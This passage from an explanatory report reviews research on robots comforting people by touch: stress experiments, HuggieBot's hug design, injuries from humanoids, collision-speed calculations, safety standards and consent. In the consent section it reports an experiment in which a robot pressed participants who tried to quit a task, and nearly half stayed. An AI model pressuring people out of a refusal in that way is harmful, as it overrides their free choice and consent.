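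The touched group improved significantly and the untouched group apparently didn't, and this can look like a difference between them. It isn't one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the touched group's negative mood falls by 4 points and the untouched group's by 3, each with a standard error (the likely size of the chance error in an average) of 1.8. The first fall is just over twice its standard error, so it counts as significant, and the second isn't. The effect of the touch is the gap between them, which is 1 point. Its standard error is

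$$\sqrt{1.8^2 + 1.8^2} \approx 2.5,$$

so the gap is well within what chance would produce. A single significant result and a single non-significant one can come from two groups that did almost exactly the same.

This doesn't show that RoBoHoN's stroking was useless, because the study was too small to find or rule out a benefit of ordinary size. With 16 people in one group and 14 in the other, an experiment would detect a true effect of 0.5 only about a quarter of the time.

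*The persuasive power of robot touch* reports a somewhat larger effect. Students whom a robot touched during a counselling conversation felt better during it, and less negative afterwards, than students it didn't touch. This comparison between groups is better evidence than RoBoHoN's, though the study was mainly about persuasion. In another simulated counselling session, included by Howcroft and colleagues, people whose hands Pepper held disclosed more and felt more attached to it, but neither result shows that their distress was relieved.

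### Comparing a robot with a person

Defenders of comforting robots can accept that a robot's touch is worse than a friend's. For a care home, the practical questions are how much worse it is and whether it is better than no touch. Few experiments compare a robot's touch with a person's, because the two are hard to match. A person brings warmth, a face and reactions, which are hard to remove without making the person act like a robot.

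Alexis Block's dissertation, *HuggieBot*, reports a stress experiment with her hugging robot. She used a version of the Trier Social Stress Test, which usually has people give a speech and do mental arithmetic in front of unsmiling judges. Participants then received one of five kinds of hug intervention, and the study compared the effects of hugging the robot with those of hugging a friendly stranger. Block measured heart rate throughout and took saliva samples at seven points over three and a half hours to track cortisol and oxytocin.

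This design has two advantages over the horror films. The test reliably causes stress that a hug could relieve, and repeated saliva samples can track a hormone that rises and falls over tens of minutes. A stranger is also the right comparison, since a robot in a hospital corridor would be no more familiar than a stranger. According to the dissertation's summary, people across Block's six studies enjoyed a robot that was soft and warm and that squeezed them. That doesn't show that the hugs helped people recover faster, which is much harder to establish.

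The University of Twente's *Hold tight* describes an experiment at Lowlands, a Dutch music festival, where Jan van Erp and Marie-Laure Snijders showed visitors a horror film with a metallic scent in the air and chairs that shook at the frightening moments. Some visitors held hands with a companion, some held hands with a stranger, some cuddled a robot and some had no contact. The university said the first analyses pointed to a link between touch and perceived stress, and that the team was still working on the remaining analyses.

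Even with complete results, the festival study couldn't isolate the difference between a person and a machine, because visitors cuddled the robot but held the humans' hands. It could still show roughly where the robot falls between a friend and nothing, which is more useful to a care home. The visitors were also an unusual sample, because they had chosen to be frightened and some had probably been drinking.

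### Children in hospital, and everyone else

Huggable, a robotic teddy bear, was first tested in a children's hospital in a pilot with two healthy children and two ill ones. Howcroft and colleagues report that the ill children touched the bear more often and more caringly than the healthy ones, and treated it like a friend their own age. A later trial in the hospital compared the bear with a similar character on a tablet and with an ordinary plush toy. The children with the robot were more cheerful and engaged, and reported less sadness and pain.

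This is the most encouraging result in the research on relief, and it comes from the kind of people these robots are meant to comfort, but it is unclear whether touch produced it. A hidden operator watched and listened to each child and talked back through the robot bear in a disguised voice, so the children had the attention of a quick-witted adult. The study compared the bear with a plush toy, which was just as huggable but couldn't talk, and with a character on a tablet, which had no body to hug. Any of the bear's advantages (its voice, its moving paws, its presence on the bed) could account for the children's better mood.

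It also provides little evidence about robots that work without an operator. If the operator produced the benefit, a hospital could get much of it by paying somebody to talk to children through a toy. That might be a good use of money, but it wouldn't ease a staff shortage.

The other systems in the review by Howcroft and colleagues provide less evidence about distress. Eight of the eleven were tested with a comparison that could show what combining speech and touch adds, but at least two of these comparisons varied the speech and not the touch. In one, Pepper invited students to shake its hand or hug it, either silently or aloud. Nearly all the work took place in single laboratory sessions, with robots that weren't designed to comfort people. Howcroft and colleagues see a pattern in which warm, soft touch does better than cold, rigid touch. They call it suggestive, which seems right, because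 soft and rigid robots mostly appeared in different experiments with different tasks.

Apart from Huggable, a prototype that nobody has tried, and a study in which people only watched videos, the review covers eight systems with a total of 328 participants. Many were students, and none took part because they were distressed. Researchers frightened some with films, gave others electric shocks, and asked the rest only to talk to a robot or hug it. In the experiments on relief described here, only Huggable's young patients and the 16 adults whose hands RoBoHoN stroked experienced a robot's touch while they had a worry of their own.

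Experiments on calm volunteers could underestimate or overestimate how much a robot's touch would help someone in distress. Packheiser and colleagues found that touch brought larger mental benefits to patients (*g* = 0.63) than to healthy people (0.37), perhaps because people who are ill or lonely want touch more. If that holds for robots, a frightened patient would benefit more than the volunteers did. But the experiments could also miss harms, because a student watching a horror film has nothing at stake if the robot gets it wrong. Someone who has just had bad news may take a robot's hand on the shoulder as a sign that nobody cared enough to come.

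Researchers could test whether a robot's touch relieves distress in hospital patients who are already frightened, since it would be unethical to give people bad news for an experiment. In 1979 Whitcher and Fisher studied the effects of a nurse's touch on patients before surgery. In a similar trial, a robot could visit every patient in the same way and say the same words, but put its hand on the hands of only a randomly chosen group of those who had agreed to be touched.

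## How a robot makes contact, and how contact can injure

Before a robot puts its hand on a frightened patient's hand, it has to detect that she is frightened and decide whether touching her would help. It then has to approach, make contact, press about as hard as she would like, and let go when she has had enough. In most experiments on comforting touch, a person or a script handles the first two steps. Engineers have studied the later steps most closely in hugs, above all with HuggieBot, which Alexis Block and her colleagues have rebuilt twice. A pat on the shoulder is simpler, but it can go wrong at the same steps.

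### Noticing distress and deciding to act

*In the Arms of a Robot* (Block, Seifi and colleagues, 2021) describes HuggieBot 3.0, the third version of the robot, which lifts its arms and asks "Can I have a hug, please?" when somebody enters its personal space. The person can then accept or decline. HuggieBot uses its camera to detect people but doesn't look for distress, so it gives visitors the same invitation whether they are laughing or crying.

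This works for a robot that waits in a corner for people to come to it. A robot that goes from bed to bed has to make the judgement itself, with software that reads older people's faces badly and may not detect that a tearful man would rather be alone. It will sometimes be wrong. Opening its arms to someone who is only squinting at the light does little harm, but putting a hand on a man who has just fallen asleep could frighten him badly. A robot that begins with a gesture people can ignore can therefore make more mistakes without serious harm than one that begins with touch.

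### Coming close

An experimenter started every hug in the first HuggieBot study, but the second version of the robot could start one itself. In *The Six Hug Commandments*, its arms began to close once its camera showed a person within 2.45 metres who was getting closer on average over several readings. The averaging kept the robot from trying to hug people who were walking away.

Block's team had chosen slow arms for safety, so people often stood awkwardly in front of the robot while its arms closed. They rated these hugs no better than hugs they started by pressing a button. HuggieBot 3.0 raises its arms first, so they have less distance to travel, and closes them only when the person steps forward. Sixteen new users rated the naturalness of this start 6.9 out of 10 on average. A more elaborate three-step version had scored 4.6 in pilot tests.

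Requiring the person to step forward is a useful safeguard because it means they start the contact. But a patient in bed can't step forward, so the robot has to cross the last metre itself. HuggieBot 3.0 also can't detect when someone has changed their mind, so it would keep its arms raised indefinitely. Its detection works well only with one person in view, which makes it unsuitable for most day rooms.

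### Soft, warm and the right size

For the first study, *Softness, Warmth, and Responsiveness Improve Robot Hugs* (2018), Block and Kuchenbecker padded and heated a PR2, the same large model that Arnold and Scheutz used in their office videos. The 30 participants were mostly young and technical. In three of their twelve hugs, the robot's softness and warmth varied, and people clearly preferred soft, warm hugs to hard, cold ones. The other nine varied in length and tightness, and people liked a robot that squeezed them and let go as soon as they were ready to end the hug.

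The PR2 couldn't adjust to anyone's size, so the experimenter set its arms for each participant. HuggieBot 2.0 uses a method from robot grippers. It closes both arms around a person at once, and each joint stops separately when it meets resistance. The shoulder joint stops at a turning force of 10 newton metres and the elbow at 5.

Block's team tested three features of a robot's hug: whether it started by camera or by button, whether it adjusted to the person's size, and whether it ended when the person signalled or after a fixed time. Each of 32 people received eight hugs, one for every combination. Only adjusting to size made a significant difference. It made the hug seem more natural and enjoyable, and the robot friendlier and more intelligent. People also praised the warmth in 100 of the 256 questionnaires, mostly after hugs that fitted them well.

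People rated the robot very safe throughout, so none of the features changed how safe they thought it was. Those ratings are weak evidence about actual safety, since 32 people are unlikely to meet a rare fault. A fault in the torque sensing could injure someone, because the arms of HuggieBot 3.0 aim for a position too tight for any human body, to make sure they always make contact, and only the torque readings stop them. False high readings had sometimes stopped the arms of HuggieBot 2.0 too early, so the team now averages three readings before a joint stops. This gives a fuller embrace, but a hug that depends on a sensor to avoid crushing someone should have a second limit that doesn't rely on that sensor.

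The robot also has to put its arms in the right place. Seven of the 32 people complained that HuggieBot 2.0 had put a hand too near their neck or on their buttocks. The third version estimates each person's height from the camera image and chooses arm positions between those measured on two people, 1.40 and 1.93 metres tall. Users then rated the placement 8.4 out of 10 for appropriateness. The lowest rating, 4, came from a tall man who hadn't stood up straight, so the robot underestimated his height. The calculation assumes that people stand upright, but many older people stoop, and people who are crying often do too.

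### Answering a squeeze

People rub, pat or squeeze during a long hug, and a robot that doesn't respond seems unaware of them. Block and colleagues asked the 32 people to hold, rub, pat or squeeze HuggieBot 2.0, and an experimenter made it respond with each of the same four gestures in turn. When people rubbed, patted or squeezed and the robot kept still, they rated its response as neutral, about 5 out of 10. They liked a squeeze best, whichever gesture they had made themselves.

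Twenty of the 32 people said that exact copying every time felt "too mechanical" because they knew what was coming, although the researchers had expected people to want their own gesture back. One person took a different gesture as a sign that the robot understood and was making its own decision, but the robot was following a schedule the researchers had drawn up in advance so that everyone would get every combination.

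HuggieBot 3.0 varies its responses on purpose. It converts the ratings from the earlier study into probabilities:

$$p(g \mid a) = \frac{\max(r_{g \mid a} - 5,\; 0)^3}{\sum_i \max(r_{i \mid a} - 5,\; 0)^3}$$

Here *r* is the average rating that people gave to response *g* after their own action *a*, and 5 is the neutral point. The robot never gives a response that scored below neutral. Cubing favours higher-rated responses, so if one scored 7 and another 6, the robot would choose the first eight times as often. After a squeeze, it squeezes back 81% of the time, rubs 10% and pats 9%. The robot therefore still copies people often, and they seem to have disliked the certainty of being copied rather than the copying itself.

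The robot has to recognise what the person did before it can choose a response. It uses an inexpensive microphone and pressure sensor inside its inflated back. A pat is loud, a squeeze raises the air pressure sharply, and a rub does neither. A program trained on recordings from these sensors correctly classified 88% of the recordings it had not been trained on, and 86% of the actions in live use with the 16 new users. The variety in the robot's responses helps to hide its mistakes, because nobody knows which response to expect.

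If a person hugging the robot holds on for a second and a half, the robot may squeeze, rub or pat them unprompted. Block and colleagues expected people to dislike this, because the students in Chen and colleagues' study had disliked comforting touch from a robot. But people enjoyed it, and many said the robot seemed to care more when it acted without a cue. Block and colleagues think the reactions differed because their users had already agreed to a hug. Their volunteers had also signed up to hug a robot, and the students had not.

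Stroking needs finer control than hugging. In the robot-arm experiments, the arms moved at 4 to 6 centimetres a second, within the range that C-tactile fibres respond to most strongly. A machine can easily keep to a speed, but keeping the force right is harder because arms curve and people fidget. A hand that follows a fixed path will press too hard at one point and lose contact at another. HuggieBot's early pats did both on some people's backs. Soft coverings, such as the towel on Cody's paddle and the velvet that RoBoHoN used, probably help because fabric gives a little where the path is wrong.

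### Letting go

A person can end a hug with HuggieBot by taking their hands off its back, which lowers the air pressure inside it, or by leaning back against its arms. In the eight-hug experiment, 17 of the 32 participants said they preferred ending the hug this way to having the robot let go one second after its arms had closed. One participant said of a hug that ended too soon, "He didn't want to hug me!"

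Some people lifted their hands briefly to get a better grip, and the robot took this as a request to let go. Block and colleagues suggest waiting to see whether the pressure comes back before letting go. That would prevent accidental releases, but it would also delay release for anyone who wanted to leave.

Leaning back to end a robot's hug takes strength. HuggieBot 3.0 opens its arms when the turning force on a joint reaches 20 newton metres in an ordinary embrace, or 40 while it is making a gesture. If the person's back pushes the arm 40 centimetres from the joint, that means 50 or 100 newtons, roughly the force needed to hold up 5 or 10 kilograms. A healthy volunteer can do this easily, but a frail person might not manage it, or might fall backwards when the arms open. During the robot's timed squeezes, which last a couple of seconds, the person can't trigger a release at all. A robot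 for care homes should always be able to detect that someone wants to be let go, because that check can run separately from everything else.

Another laboratory's robot released users only when it detected that they had stopped touching it. Block and colleagues report that some users hugged the air without ever touching the robot, so it did not let go and an experimenter had to free them.

A hand on the shoulder is easier to escape, unless the person is sitting against a high chair back or lying in bed. In those positions the robot needs to detect them pushing its arm away, but few robots have touch sensors all over, because such skins are expensive and slow to make. In *Requirement-Driven Design of Whole-Body Social Tactile Sensing via Virtual Human–Robot Interaction*, Crowder, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how densely the sensors need to be placed. They recorded 18 people touching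 a virtual humanoid in eight ways and simulated sensors of different densities on its arm. Recognition of the type of touch stopped improving at about one sensor per 1.3 square centimetres. The simulated sensors registered contact but not its force, so a resting hand and a shove could look the same in any one reading.

### When a language model decides

A designer might let a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, decide when a robot should touch someone. Unlike HuggieBot, the model could follow what a person is saying. But it would bring two problems, and HuggieBot gives some idea of both.

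The first is delay. HuggieBot 3.0 classifies its sensor readings about four and a half times a second. During pilot tests, a fault halved the sensors' sampling rate, and people noticed at once. Several said the robot seemed to be doing random things at random intervals. A language model that needs a second or two to compose an answer could easily be slower still. A pat on the shoulder chosen while a man is sobbing might arrive after he has stopped.

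The other problem is that a language model is unpredictable. It may respond differently to two nearly identical sentences, and nobody can list its responses in advance. HuggieBot's behaviour is also random, but it picks from four gestures that people had already tried and rated, and an engineer can read the probabilities off a diagram. People liked a little surprise during a hug they had agreed to, but there is no reason to think they would like being surprised about whether a machine will touch them.

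A sensible design would let the model choose only from a short list of gestures and leave the movement to a fast conventional controller that limits speed and force and can refuse or stop a gesture. The robot should never have to wait for the model before letting go. These limits would make the model's bad decisions less dangerous but wouldn't prevent them. The robot could still gently pat a woman who had told it a minute earlier to leave her alone. Offering objects suits a slow model better, because it matters little if the robot holds out a tissue two seconds late.

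### Guiding older people by the arm

Most of these design studies used fairly young adults. *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance* (Leven, Ackermann and colleagues, July 2026) reported on 24 people aged 68 to 88 who walked along a hospital corridor with TIAGo Pro, a robot with humanlike arms on a wheeled base. They walked beside it without touching, held its wrist, linked arms with it, or rested a forearm on its forearm. An experimenter two metres behind drove the robot at no more than half a metre a second.

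The forces were small. The typical participant pressed with about 9 newtons when holding the wrist, 6 when linking arms and 14 when resting the forearm. The last is roughly the weight of a 1.5-kilogram bag. People felt very safe in all four conditions. Linking arms was rated worst on every question. Its overall score was 7.4 out of 10, compared with 8.9 for resting the forearm, 8.5 for holding the wrist and 8.6 for no contact.

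Leven and colleagues conclude that older people prefer gentle, stable touch to walking without contact. The ratings hardly support that, because 8.9 and 8.6 are very close when individual scores varied by nearly two points. Skin conductance also rose slightly more with linked arms or forearm contact than without contact, but only when compared with sitting down beforehand. The researchers use people's distance from the robot as a measure of trust, and say that people trusted it less when they linked arms. But linked arms allow only about 13 centimetres of sideways movement, so the difference was less than 3 centimetres.

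The dislike of linked arms is still informative because that hold left people the least room to move and was the hardest to get out of. With the other two, a person could lift a hand or an arm to get free. In every contact condition the robot held out its arm and waited, so the participants started the touch themselves. They were also fit, had no cognitive impairment, and normally walked at more than twice the robot's top speed. A resident who needs the arm to stay upright would lean on it much harder and couldn't let go so easily.

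### Injuries that people have reported

Humanoids that were performing caused most of the injuries in recent reports. The OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026) describes a Unitree humanoid that kicked a five-year-old girl in the face during a martial arts show at a science museum in Hubei. She lost four teeth, and the museum's operator reached a settlement with her family. In the OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026), a robot dancing in a shopping mall hit a child in the face with its arm and kept dancing. In the OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025), the robot was copying a person's movements when it kicked the engineer. The OECD's monitor uses AI to write these summaries from news coverage, so some details may be inaccurate.

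A Unitree G1 robot in a clown wig kicked a boy in the stomach at a show in Xinjiang on 1 June 2026 (date from the AI Incident Database). According to NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral*, he wasn't seriously hurt, but his mother complained that the staff were slow to react. Prada (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, reports that engineers said the robot was working "as intended". If so, the kick was part of the routine rather than a malfunction, and the boy was standing in its path.

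The Daily Caller News Foundation (2026), citing the website Futurism, describes another injury, in which a G1 fell during a martial arts performance and then hit a man in the nose. His nose bled, but the injury didn't appear life-threatening.

These cases are weak evidence of how often care robots hurt people, because a comforting robot wouldn't be doing spin kicks and people film shows far more than they film care homes. They do show how some injuries happen. The Shaanxi robot apparently didn't detect the child, and the experts in that report want collision-avoidance systems to be compulsory for robots in public places. Such a system would help a comforting robot on its way to someone, but it can't protect the person once the robot is supposed to make contact.

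### How fast a hand may arrive

Engineers who put robots to work beside people use a simple model of a collision. They treat the part of the body that the robot hits as a spring. A moving mass *m* at speed *v* carries the energy ½*mv*², and a spring of stiffness *k* that has squeezed until it pushes back with force *F* has absorbed *F*²/2*k*. If the body absorbs all the energy, the two are equal, and the highest acceptable speed is

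$$v = \frac{F}{\sqrt{k\,m}}, \qquad \frac{1}{m} = \frac{1}{m_{\text{robot}}} + \frac{1}{m_{\text{person}}}$$

*F* is the largest force the designer allows on that part of the body, and *m* combines the moving mass of the robot's arm with the mass of the body part behind the point of contact.

For a pat on the shoulder, take some round figures chosen for illustration, not limits from a standard. The designer allows 100 newtons, about the weight of 10 kilograms. The shoulder gives by a millimetre for every 35 newtons, so *k* is 35,000 newtons per metre. The moving part of the arm has a mass of 2 kilograms and the trunk behind the shoulder 40, so *m* is about 1.9. Then

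$$v = \frac{100}{\sqrt{35{,}000 \times 1.9}} \approx 0.39 \text{ metres per second}.$$

The hand can cover the last 40 centimetres in about a second. Halving the permitted force halves the acceptable speed. Adding a layer of foam that compresses by a millimetre for every 5 newtons lowers the combined stiffness to about 4,400 newtons per metre and raises the acceptable speed to 1.1 metres a second, as long as the foam doesn't squash flat. The softness people like in a hug therefore also makes contact safer.

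A fall is much worse, because more mass hits the person at a higher speed. The G1 weighs about 70 pounds (32 kilograms), according to Prada. If it topples onto someone's shoulder, perhaps a third of that mass effectively contributes to the impact. At 2 metres a second, the same model gives a force of around 1,000 newtons, ten times the limit in the example. The real figure could be quite different, since shoulders don't behave like springs under such a load.

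Pressing the emergency stop may not prevent this. A robot on a wide wheeled base stays put when the power goes off, but one that balances on two legs may fall over. HuggieBot has a heavy V-shaped base and a counterweight so that even a large person walking into it at speed won't tip it. Block and colleagues also mention an older hugging robot, Robovie-III, which balanced on wheels, had no padding over its metal parts and used the person it was hugging to help it stay upright. Relying on a person for balance would be a bad idea with anyone who has trouble standing. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a humanoid from Agility Robotics that drops to its knees when a person comes around the corner. A kneeling robot has less far to fall, but it is no use for putting an arm around someone.

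The model also covers only blows after which the body can move away. If the robot's hand pins a person against a wall or a mattress, the force depends on how hard the motors push, not on how fast the hand arrived, so the robot needs a separate limit on pressing force. A hug is this kind of contact throughout. The model leaves out the shape of the hand too, though a hard fingertip concentrates the same force on a much smaller patch of skin than a padded palm does.

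### Frail people

The force limit and the stiffness in the formula depend on the person being touched, so a limit that suits a healthy factory worker won't necessarily suit anybody else. A factory worker is usually an adult who knows the robot is there, can step back and will complain if it hurts. A resident with dementia may not know the robot is there, be able to step back or complain. Someone with nerve damage may not feel that the robot is pressing too hard.

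Older skin can tear when something drags across it, as a stroking hand does, and the collision model ignores sideways force. Brittle bones can break under a load that would only bruise a younger person, and people who take blood thinners bruise easily. The most serious injury might come from a fall, since a nudge that a worker would hardly notice could knock an unsteady person off balance.

If a designer cut the permitted force to a quarter, the hand in the example above would arrive at about 10 centimetres a second and take four seconds to cover 40 centimetres. That is gentler, but HuggieBot's users disliked waiting for slow arms, and a hand that creeps towards someone's shoulder may be more alarming than a faster one. Padding and a light arm are better ways to make contact safer, because they don't slow the gesture.

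A robot that hugs one resident after another could carry germs between them, just as a carer's uniform can, and fabric is harder to wipe down than plastic. HuggieBot wears a robe, a sweatshirt and mittens over its heating pads, and during the Covid pandemic Block's team sanitised it thoroughly between participants. Washable covers would help, but changing them between residents would add to the work of the staff the robot is supposed to relieve.

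### Standards and law in late 2026

In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025), Sárosi reviewed 121 studies of humanoid safety from 2021 to 2025 and found that the key safety standards lag behind the technology. Which standard applies to a comforting robot depends on where it works and how it stays upright.

The closest fit is ISO 13482, a 2014 standard from the International Organization for Standardization that is about to be replaced. In June 2026 the revision was a final draft awaiting formal approval, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*. The revision covers robots in personal and commercial use, including their physical contact with people, but excludes industrial and medical applications. A humanoid that pats residents' hands in a care home should therefore be covered, but the same robot may not be if its manufacturer sells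 it to hospitals as a treatment for anxiety.

ISO 10218 covers industrial robots. Its recent revision absorbed TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work alongside people, according to The Robot Report. TS 15066 is for workplaces, though designers of care robots may want to borrow from it because it covers contact in detail. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, an early draft of rules common to all robots, defines an industrial environment as one that excludes the public or restricts its access, whereas people of "any age or ability" may use a service robot.

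Neither ISO 10218 nor ISO 13482 deals properly with industrial robots that have to balance. According to the proposal for a new standard, published by the British trade association MTA, ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of moving around and ISO 13482 doesn't apply in factories. The proposal led to ISO 25785-1, which had reached the committee draft stage by June 2026. Germany's standards body, DIN, lists a European version that began in January. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* defines such robots as machines that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power.

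ISO 25785-1, the draft standard that deals with balancing, won't cover a humanoid in a care home even when it is finished, because it excludes homes and other non-industrial settings. It also excludes robots whose movement is entirely under an operator's control, and specific hygiene requirements. The draft assumes trained workers and refers readers to ISO 13482 for robots outside industry, so the safety of a two-legged robot leaning over a bed depends on how well the revised ISO 13482 handles falls.

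Standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract relies on them. In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, replaces a 2006 directive, and the changeover was set at adoption for January 2027. Genorma, which tracks European standards, links the revision of ISO 13482 to both laws. This matters to manufacturers because EU law presumes that a machine meets its safety requirements if it follows a standard that the European Commission has officially listed for them. Without a listed standard, a company can still sell a robot that hugs people, but it has to show by other means that the hug is safe.

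## Whether an upset person can consent

A robot's hug can be safe but unwelcome. A middle position between supporting and opposing comfort from robots is that a robot may comfort someone only in ways that the person invites, can easily refuse and can end at once. On this view, a robot could offer a crying man a tissue or its hand, but it couldn't put an arm around him just because its software had detected tears.

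The best reason for this rule is that the upset person knows whether they want company and the robot doesn't. If the robot only makes offers, its misreadings do little harm, because the person can ignore them. The rule also fits the experiments, in which people enjoyed HuggieBot's unprompted squeezes once they had accepted a hug but responded less favorably to Cody's uninvited stroking. It also lets each person decide what a machine's gesture is worth when the robot offers it, including someone who knows that the robot feels nothing and takes its hand anyway.

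But the rule relies entirely on the person's choice, and people in distress may find it hard to choose.

### What consent to touch requires

Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz (2019), in *When Exceptions are the Norm*, base their account of consent on the law on deliberate wrongs, such as hitting people or taking their property. Actual consent is a person's own willingness, which they may express in words or actions. If a head waiter asks "May I?" and a diner holds out his arms, the diner has agreed to let the waiter take his coat but not pat him down, though neither of them mentioned the coat.

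The law also accepts weaker substitutes for actual consent. Consent is apparent when somebody reasonably but wrongly believes that a person is willing, as when a nurse takes a patient's blood pressure without knowing that he hates physical contact. Consent is presumed when somebody knows that the person hasn't agreed but reasonably believes they would if there were time to ask, as when a passer-by pushes a child out of the path of a car. Both substitutes usually depend on custom or an emergency. The nurse can rely on what normally happens in clinics, but there is no settled custom of robots comforting people that would justify one in stroking a stranger's arm.

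Consent counts only if the person has the relevant information, has the capacity to decide, and agrees freely. They can change their mind at any time.

HuggieBot's volunteers were calm and well informed. Block and colleagues gave them time to read a consent form and ask questions, and they signed a separate release for the video. An experimenter then explained how to end a hug and showed them the emergency stop. Someone who has just had bad news takes in very little, so a hospital would have to explain its robot to patients on admission, including that it feels nothing.

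Sarathy and colleagues list children, people with mental disorders and people who are drunk as lacking the legal capacity to consent. They don't list people who are upset, and a sobbing man can usually still say whether he wants a hug. Treating distress as incapacity would let other people decide for him.

Consent is harder to establish when the person has dementia. Under England's Mental Capacity Act, capacity depends on the decision and the moment. A woman may be able to decide whether to hold a robot's hand even if she can't manage her money, and she needs to remember the explanation only long enough to decide. But ten minutes later she may not know why a machine is holding her hand. Her earlier agreement is then little use to her, so the robot would have to keep checking that she still agrees.

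A parent usually agrees on a child's behalf, which can leave the child with no say. Block and colleagues describe inflatable vests that squeeze autistic children to calm them. Someone else can inflate the vest remotely, so the child may not know who sent the squeeze or why. Temple Grandin, an autistic animal scientist, designed a squeeze machine that presses users between two foam panels. Users set the pressure and duration themselves, so her machine fits the middle position and the vests do not.

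Depending on a robot for other help makes its comfort harder to refuse. Suppose a robot that brings a resident her meals and helps her to the bathroom also offers her its hand. She may take it because she fears that refusing will make the robot, or the staff, less helpful. She might accept a human carer's pat for the same reason, but she can read the carer's face, whereas she can't tell what the robot's software does with a refusal. A care home should make sure that refusing comfort doesn't change anything else the robot does, and should tell her so. She also needs a safe way to withdraw if she is leaning on the robot's arm.

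### Knowing the facts and going along anyway

Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Isn’t Power*, doubt that information protects people as well as the law tends to assume. They ask whether people who know the facts about a social robot can respond to it rationally. Even infants treat lifelike movement as a sign of a social being, and adults become attached to film characters they know are fictional.

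Their most striking evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers gave participants dull tasks and told them they could quit at any time. When anyone tried to quit, a robot urged them to continue. Almost half obeyed, although many thought the robot was broken or mistaken. Some said they obeyed because they believed a robot couldn't respond to anything unexpected.

People who can't get out of a boring task may also struggle to refuse a robot holding out its arms. Berzuk and colleagues conclude that even a well-informed person hasn't consented if the decision was never really theirs.

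People can consent while acting on instinct or feeling. They accept hugs from friends out of loneliness or habit, without weighing any facts, and they have still agreed. The experiment supports only a narrower point, that permission to quit does little to protect people if the robot argues when they try. A comforting robot should therefore accept the first "no" without asking why or making a sad face.

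Berzuk and colleagues also compare robot makers with bars. A bar profits from drinking that weakens its customers' judgement, so the law requires it to take some care of them. Similarly, a company whose robot puts people at ease should take more responsibility for what they then agree to. The comparison suits comforting robots because their users may already be less able to look after their own interests.

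### Four acts and how easily people can refuse them

The acts that a robot might use to comfort someone differ in what they demand of a person who doesn't want them.

| Act | How the person accepts | What refusing takes | If the robot has misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding out a tissue | Takes it | Nothing | The person has to ignore a tissue |
| Holding out an open hand | Puts a hand in it | Nothing, unless the robot keeps waiting | The person may feel awkward |
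| Asking, "Would you like me to hold your hand?" | Says yes or nods | An answer, unless the robot treats silence as a no | The person has to deal with a question while crying |
| Touching without notice | Has no chance to beforehand | Pulling away or protesting afterwards | The robot has already touched someone who didn't want it |

Offering a tissue leaves the person the most choice, provided the robot can take it back. Berzuk and colleagues point out that some robots can hand things over but can't take them back, so the person has to keep them. This hardly matters with a tissue but would with a hot drink.

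A robot that keeps holding out its hand can become a nuisance. MIT students who worked late in the same room as KISMET, a robot with an expressive face, put up a curtain because its gaze distracted them. In *Rethinking Privacy in the Age of Social Robots*, Coggins (2024) uses this story to argue that privacy includes being able to refuse or end an interaction, even if nobody learns anything about you. A robot that holds out its hand to a crying man for five minutes isn't leaving him alone, even if it never touches him. It should withdraw the offer after a few seconds.

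A spoken question makes the robot's purpose clearest, but it is also the hardest to respond to for someone who can barely speak. The robot should ask permission rather than just announce the touch, since a spoken warning from the robot Cody didn't make its touch more welcome.

### How invitations work in practice

In *Multimodal prompts effectively elicit robot-initiated social touch interactions*, Gujran and Jung (2023) tested whether people understand a robot's invitation to touch without words. The robot Pepper chatted with 50 students for five to ten minutes and tried to start five friendly touches, including a handshake when they met and a goodbye hug. It invited half the students through movement alone, such as holding out its hand or opening its arms, and the other half through both movement and speech, such as "Let me shake your hand."

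Howcroft and colleagues report that the robot's movements alone failed to get students to touch it, and that adding words greatly increased how often they did. An open hand may therefore let people refuse without making clear what they are refusing. A person in tears is probably even less likely to understand the gesture.

The experiment is better evidence of whether Pepper's invitation was clear than of whether students consented. The researchers counted a touch as a success, and "Let me give you a hug" is closer to an announcement than a question. Some students may have hugged Pepper because they wanted to, and others because it seemed rude not to. Researchers studying consent would ask students afterwards whether they had wanted the hug and how hard it would have been to decline.

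HuggieBot asks "Can I have a hug, please?" and doesn't hug a person who does nothing. Block and colleagues recommend that any robot that initiates a hug should wait for the person to respond, so that the hug is consensual and well timed. But the experimenter had introduced HuggieBot to the volunteers as a robot "that loves to hug", so the studies can't show how easily an upset stranger would turn it down.

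The wording is also wrong for comforting someone, because it suggests that the robot needs a hug. Coggins cites Sherry Turkle's argument that people may put the imagined needs of babylike robots before their own. A woman who has just lost her husband shouldn't have to worry about disappointing a machine. "Would you like a hug?" would be easier to refuse.

### A refusal, a silence and a man who freezes

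Suppose a man is crying in a hospital corridor while surgeons operate on his wife. A humanoid stops two metres away, leaving him room to get past. It holds out a tissue and asks whether he would like it to hold his hand.

If an upset person shakes his head, the robot should put the tissues within his reach and leave. Sarathy and colleagues distinguish between denying consent and withholding it for now. If he says "not yet", the robot could reasonably come back once. If he says "no", it shouldn't come back, and it should tell any other robots on the ward, or he may have to keep refusing.

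The man might instead say nothing and keep looking at the floor. He may not have heard, or he may be hoping the robot will go away. Sarathy and colleagues describe a taxi passenger who keeps quiet while the driver goes past a place that brings back a trauma. The silence might protect the driver in court, but a considerate driver who saw the passenger's eyes close would suggest another route. The robot has even less reason to take silence as consent, because the passenger at least chose to get into the taxi. It should treat the man's silence as a refusal of touch, though it can still leave the tissues on the next chair.

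The most difficult case is a person who agrees to be touched and then freezes. A crying man might put his hand in the robot's, then a few seconds later go rigid, stop crying and stare ahead without pulling away. Some people freeze when they are frightened, and this can look like calming down. If the software measures success by whether the crying stops, it will record his fear as a good result. HuggieBot lets go when a person lifts their hands or leans back, but someone who has frozen does neither.

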